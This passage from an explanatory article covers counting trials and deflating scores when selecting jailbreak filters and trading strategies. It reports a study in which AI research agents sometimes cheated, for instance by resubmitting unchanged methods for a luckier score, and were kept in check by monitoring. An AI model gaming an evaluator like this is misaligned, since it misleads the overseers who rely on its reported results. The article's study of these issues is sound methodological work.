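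Choosing among baselines also inflates the result, and the trial count doesn't reflect this. If the team tests five equally good reference filters on separate sets of 500 prompts and compares its winner with the lowest-scoring one, the baseline will be about 2.1 points too low on average. The team should name the baseline before testing it.

### Other people's runs

Whether a trial counts does not depend on who ran it. Suppose four colleagues each develop one of the four ideas for a filter and try 30 configurations each. The company publishes the best filter, which is the best of 120 configurations. If its developer counts only the 30 in their own project, the hurdle falls from 84.6% to 83.7%. Trials by a colleague who used the same prompts to test a spam filter do not count, because the company could not have published that filter as a jailbreak defence.

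Trials from earlier projects on the same test prompts count if their results influenced the current candidates. A design kept from last year's search may have been chosen partly because of luck on these prompts. For public test sets, nobody knows how many such trials there have been. CXO Advisory notes that trials inherited from past research are also difficult to account for in backtests. A team can avoid the problem by writing new prompts and counting every configuration it scores on them.

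No team can count the trials of companies that never publish. If 100 companies each test one filter and only the lucky ones publish, each correctly reports one trial, but the published scores will still be too high on average.

### Searches run by AI agents

An AI agent that writes, trains and tests its own candidates can run hundreds of trials before a person looks at any of them. Every scored candidate counts as a trial, even if no person saw it, because the agent used the scores to decide which candidates to show people.

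In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and compliance with jailbreaks, in small language models. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate evaluator, which returned scores on three to five benchmarks but never showed the agent the test examples.

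The researchers kept this search separate from the final test. They took the methods that led on the agents' benchmarks and chose the one that did best on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They then tested that method with Petri, an automated audit that tries to provoke misbehaviour in conversations of one, three or five turns. They hadn't used Petri scores to select any method, so luck in the search couldn't inflate the result. The chosen methods did better than the original models in almost every Petri comparison.

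The unseen benchmark also gives a fair result if the method was chosen without using it. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the top method from the agents' own leaderboard on that benchmark, where it beat the original model on all ten problems. In a separate experiment with larger models, the agents optimised Petri scores directly, so a high Petri score there isn't an independent test.

Their comparison with human researchers lacks this protection, as they acknowledge. The agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. The human researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the problems, about four per problem, and couldn't revise them after seeing a score. If all the methods had been equally good and their scores independent, the best of 150 would have beaten the best of four by about 1.6 standard errors on average.

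Chen and colleagues also monitored 1,601 agent runs and excluded the 2.4% in which they found cheating. One common form was to submit an unchanged method again in the hope of a higher score, which a ledger that counts only distinct methods would not record. Gençay's ledger counts distinct evaluations, which works for backtests because the same strategy on the same prices always gets the same score. A chatbot's answers vary, and a judge's verdicts can too, so a ledger of robustness results should have one row for every score. For the noisy filter in the earlier 200-prompt example, five identical submissions would raise the best score by about 2.5 points on average.

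The agents also had to write a description of each method before seeing its result, and the evaluator accepted only code that a monitoring program had approved. These rules make it harder to invent a reason for a lucky result afterwards.

Readers cannot tell from a data set's name whether it was part of a search. In *VST*, the trading agents may read results from the "test segment" while they work, and only a further period, the holdout, is closed to every agent and kept out of every decision. AI assistants can also use up test data by looking at it. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* discloses that the researchers' assistant had looked at two statistics on the test period before they designed their exploratory study, and that this influenced the design.

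### How exact the count must be

A rough count is usually enough because the hurdle grows slowly with the number of trials. Going from 545 to 1,620 trials nearly triples the count but raises the hurdle's distance from the baseline by only about 10%. In the trading study, the hurdle would rise from a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26 to 0.29. For filters with a true robust accuracy of 80%, each tested on a separate set of 500 prompts, it would rise from 5.5 to 6.0 points above the baseline. Gençay points out that even going from 100 trials to 10,000 multiplies the distance from the baseline by only about 1.5.

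Reporting a whole search as one trial is a serious error even when the search is small. Reporting three trials as one leaves out a correction of 1.5 points, which is more than the difference between the corrections for 545 and 1,620 trials.

In the running example with separate prompts, the winner at 85.4% had a deflated value of 68% with 120 trials. That value would be 78% with 60 trials and 59% with 240. None of these is close to 95%, so a team unsure whether it ran 60 or 240 trials can still reach the right conclusion. A team that is unsure should use the higher count.

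### When nobody knows the number of trials

Readers usually have no count at all. López de Prado, whom Benefits Canada quotes on the subject, says that journals don't know how many experiments lie behind the papers they receive. A reader can still calculate the break-even count, which is the number of trials at which the hurdle would equal the reported score. To find it, solve

m(N) = (reported score − baseline) / σ

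for N. The winner's lead of 5.4 points, divided by the standard error of 1.79, is 3.02. The exact m(N) reaches 3.02 at roughly 475 trials. The reader can then judge whether the team might have tried that many. If the team had scored four checkpoints from each of its 120 runs, for example, it would have had 480 trials, although checkpoints from one run are too similar to count as fully independent.

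The simpler formula √(2 ln N) is easy to invert, but it puts the break-even point at too few trials. At 475 trials it gives 3.51 instead of 3.02, and it reaches 3.02 at N = e^(3.02²/2), or only 95. Because the count grows exponentially with the square of the lead, a 16% error in the hurdle becomes a fivefold error in the number of trials. A reader who used 95 would wrongly conclude that the winner of a search of 120 filters had not beaten its hurdle.

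A result can be unconvincing even when the count is below break-even. At 475 trials the deflated value is 50%, and about 45% of searches among equally good filters would produce a winner at least this strong. Bonferroni's method gives a stricter limit. One filter no better than the baseline has a 0.127% chance of reaching 85.4%, and 5% divided by 0.127% is about 39, so the score is significant at the 5% level if the team tried no more than 39 configurations. The team tried 120, which is above that limit but below the roughly 475 at which the score would be worthless as evidence.

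When all the filters and the baseline share the same prompts, the limit on the number of trials is much higher. The exact test on the 41 disagreements gave a probability of about 1 in 79,000, so the same 85.4% would remain significant after correcting for up to about 3,900 trials.

### A filled-in reporting table

The safety team could report its search on shared prompts as follows. The score on fresh prompts and the spread are invented for illustration.

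| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number of trials, N | 120 |
| How the team counted | Automatic log of every score on the test prompts: 4 ideas × 5 sets of hyperparameters × 3 seeds × 2 system prompts. No test scores for other checkpoints. Two runs crashed before scoring and ran again. |
| Spread across trials | Standard deviation of 1.8 points around an average of 80.0% |
| Item overlap | Same 500 prompts for all 120 filters and the baseline; two filters typically disagree on 8% |
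| Raw score | 85.4% (427 of 500); baseline 80.0% |
| Hurdle | 82.3% |
| Deflated value | 99% |
| Highest N at which the lead is significant at 5% | About 3,900 |
| Score on fresh items | 84.0% (420 of 500 new prompts); baseline 79.6% |

The report should also name the attack and the judge and state the limit on refusals, because the hurdle doesn't account for a weak attack or a biased judge.

A reader can use the spread and the overlap to check the fresh score. The usable noise at 8% disagreement is 0.89 points, which accounts for a quarter of the variance among the scores. Shrinkage therefore removes a quarter of the winner's 5.4-point lead and predicts a true score of about 84.0%. A fresh score of 80% would have been surprising enough to investigate. The fresh score needs no correction if the team tests only the chosen filter and the baseline on the new prompts and reports the result whatever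 it is.

### Gaming and cost

A team can understate its trial count without inventing any numbers. For example, it can treat each month's work as a separate project, or score candidates informally on 100 of the test prompts and log only the promising ones. It can also group similar runs after seeing the scores and count each group as one effective trial.

Logging every access to the test data makes it harder to underreport trials. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, a software lock guarded the 2026 data and recorded each read. An auditor could also compare the ledger of trials with the bill for the judge. A ledger of 20 trials would not match a bill for the 60,000 verdicts that 120 filters need.

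Another way to game the correction is to keep searching until the result looks good. Gençay plots the best score against the rising hurdle after every trial, and this is a useful way to follow a search. But even among many equally good filters, the best score is above its hurdle in over 40% of searches. A team that can stop at any time therefore has a good chance of being able to stop while its best score is above the hurdle. It should decide the number of trials in advance, or at least report why it stopped.

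The ledger takes little work to keep, since each trial adds only a row. All 60,000 pass/fail results, which the team needs to calculate disagreement rates, fit in one small file. The larger drawback is that a company that discloses 120 trials may look worse than a competitor that says nothing about its own search. Reviewers can reduce this disadvantage by calculating the break-even count for every paper that doesn't report N.

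### Preregistration

If a team writes down one filter, one test and one baseline before it sees any test score, the number of trials is one and the hurdle equals the baseline. In the running example, about 83% is then enough for significance at the 5% level, whereas the best of 120 on separate prompts needs 86%.

A preregistered idea can still fail. Gençay registered a set of trading rules that he used himself and counted it as a single trial. On gold prices from 2007 to 2016, the rules gained 34%, with a probabilistic Sharpe ratio of 85%. From 2017 to 2025 they lost 13%, while gold gained 257%. Counting one trial is fair only if nobody had tuned the rules on the same years before registering them.

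*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* used a cryptographic hash of its plan and code, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the files. A lock released the test data only if the fingerprint still matched. The main model's readings had a correlation of 0.065 with the day's price moves in the final validation quarter, but only 0.020 on the test data. The researchers also kept a dated log of every departure from the plan, including their decision to keep three commercial models that had failed the planned screening tests.

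The researchers registered the plan after the test period had ended, so readers have to trust that nobody had already used the data. The researchers disclose that five of them had worked on an earlier study whose data overlapped with the test period, and they have registered another test on news published after the models' release. A safety team can get the same protection by writing its final attack prompts only after it has stopped changing the filter.
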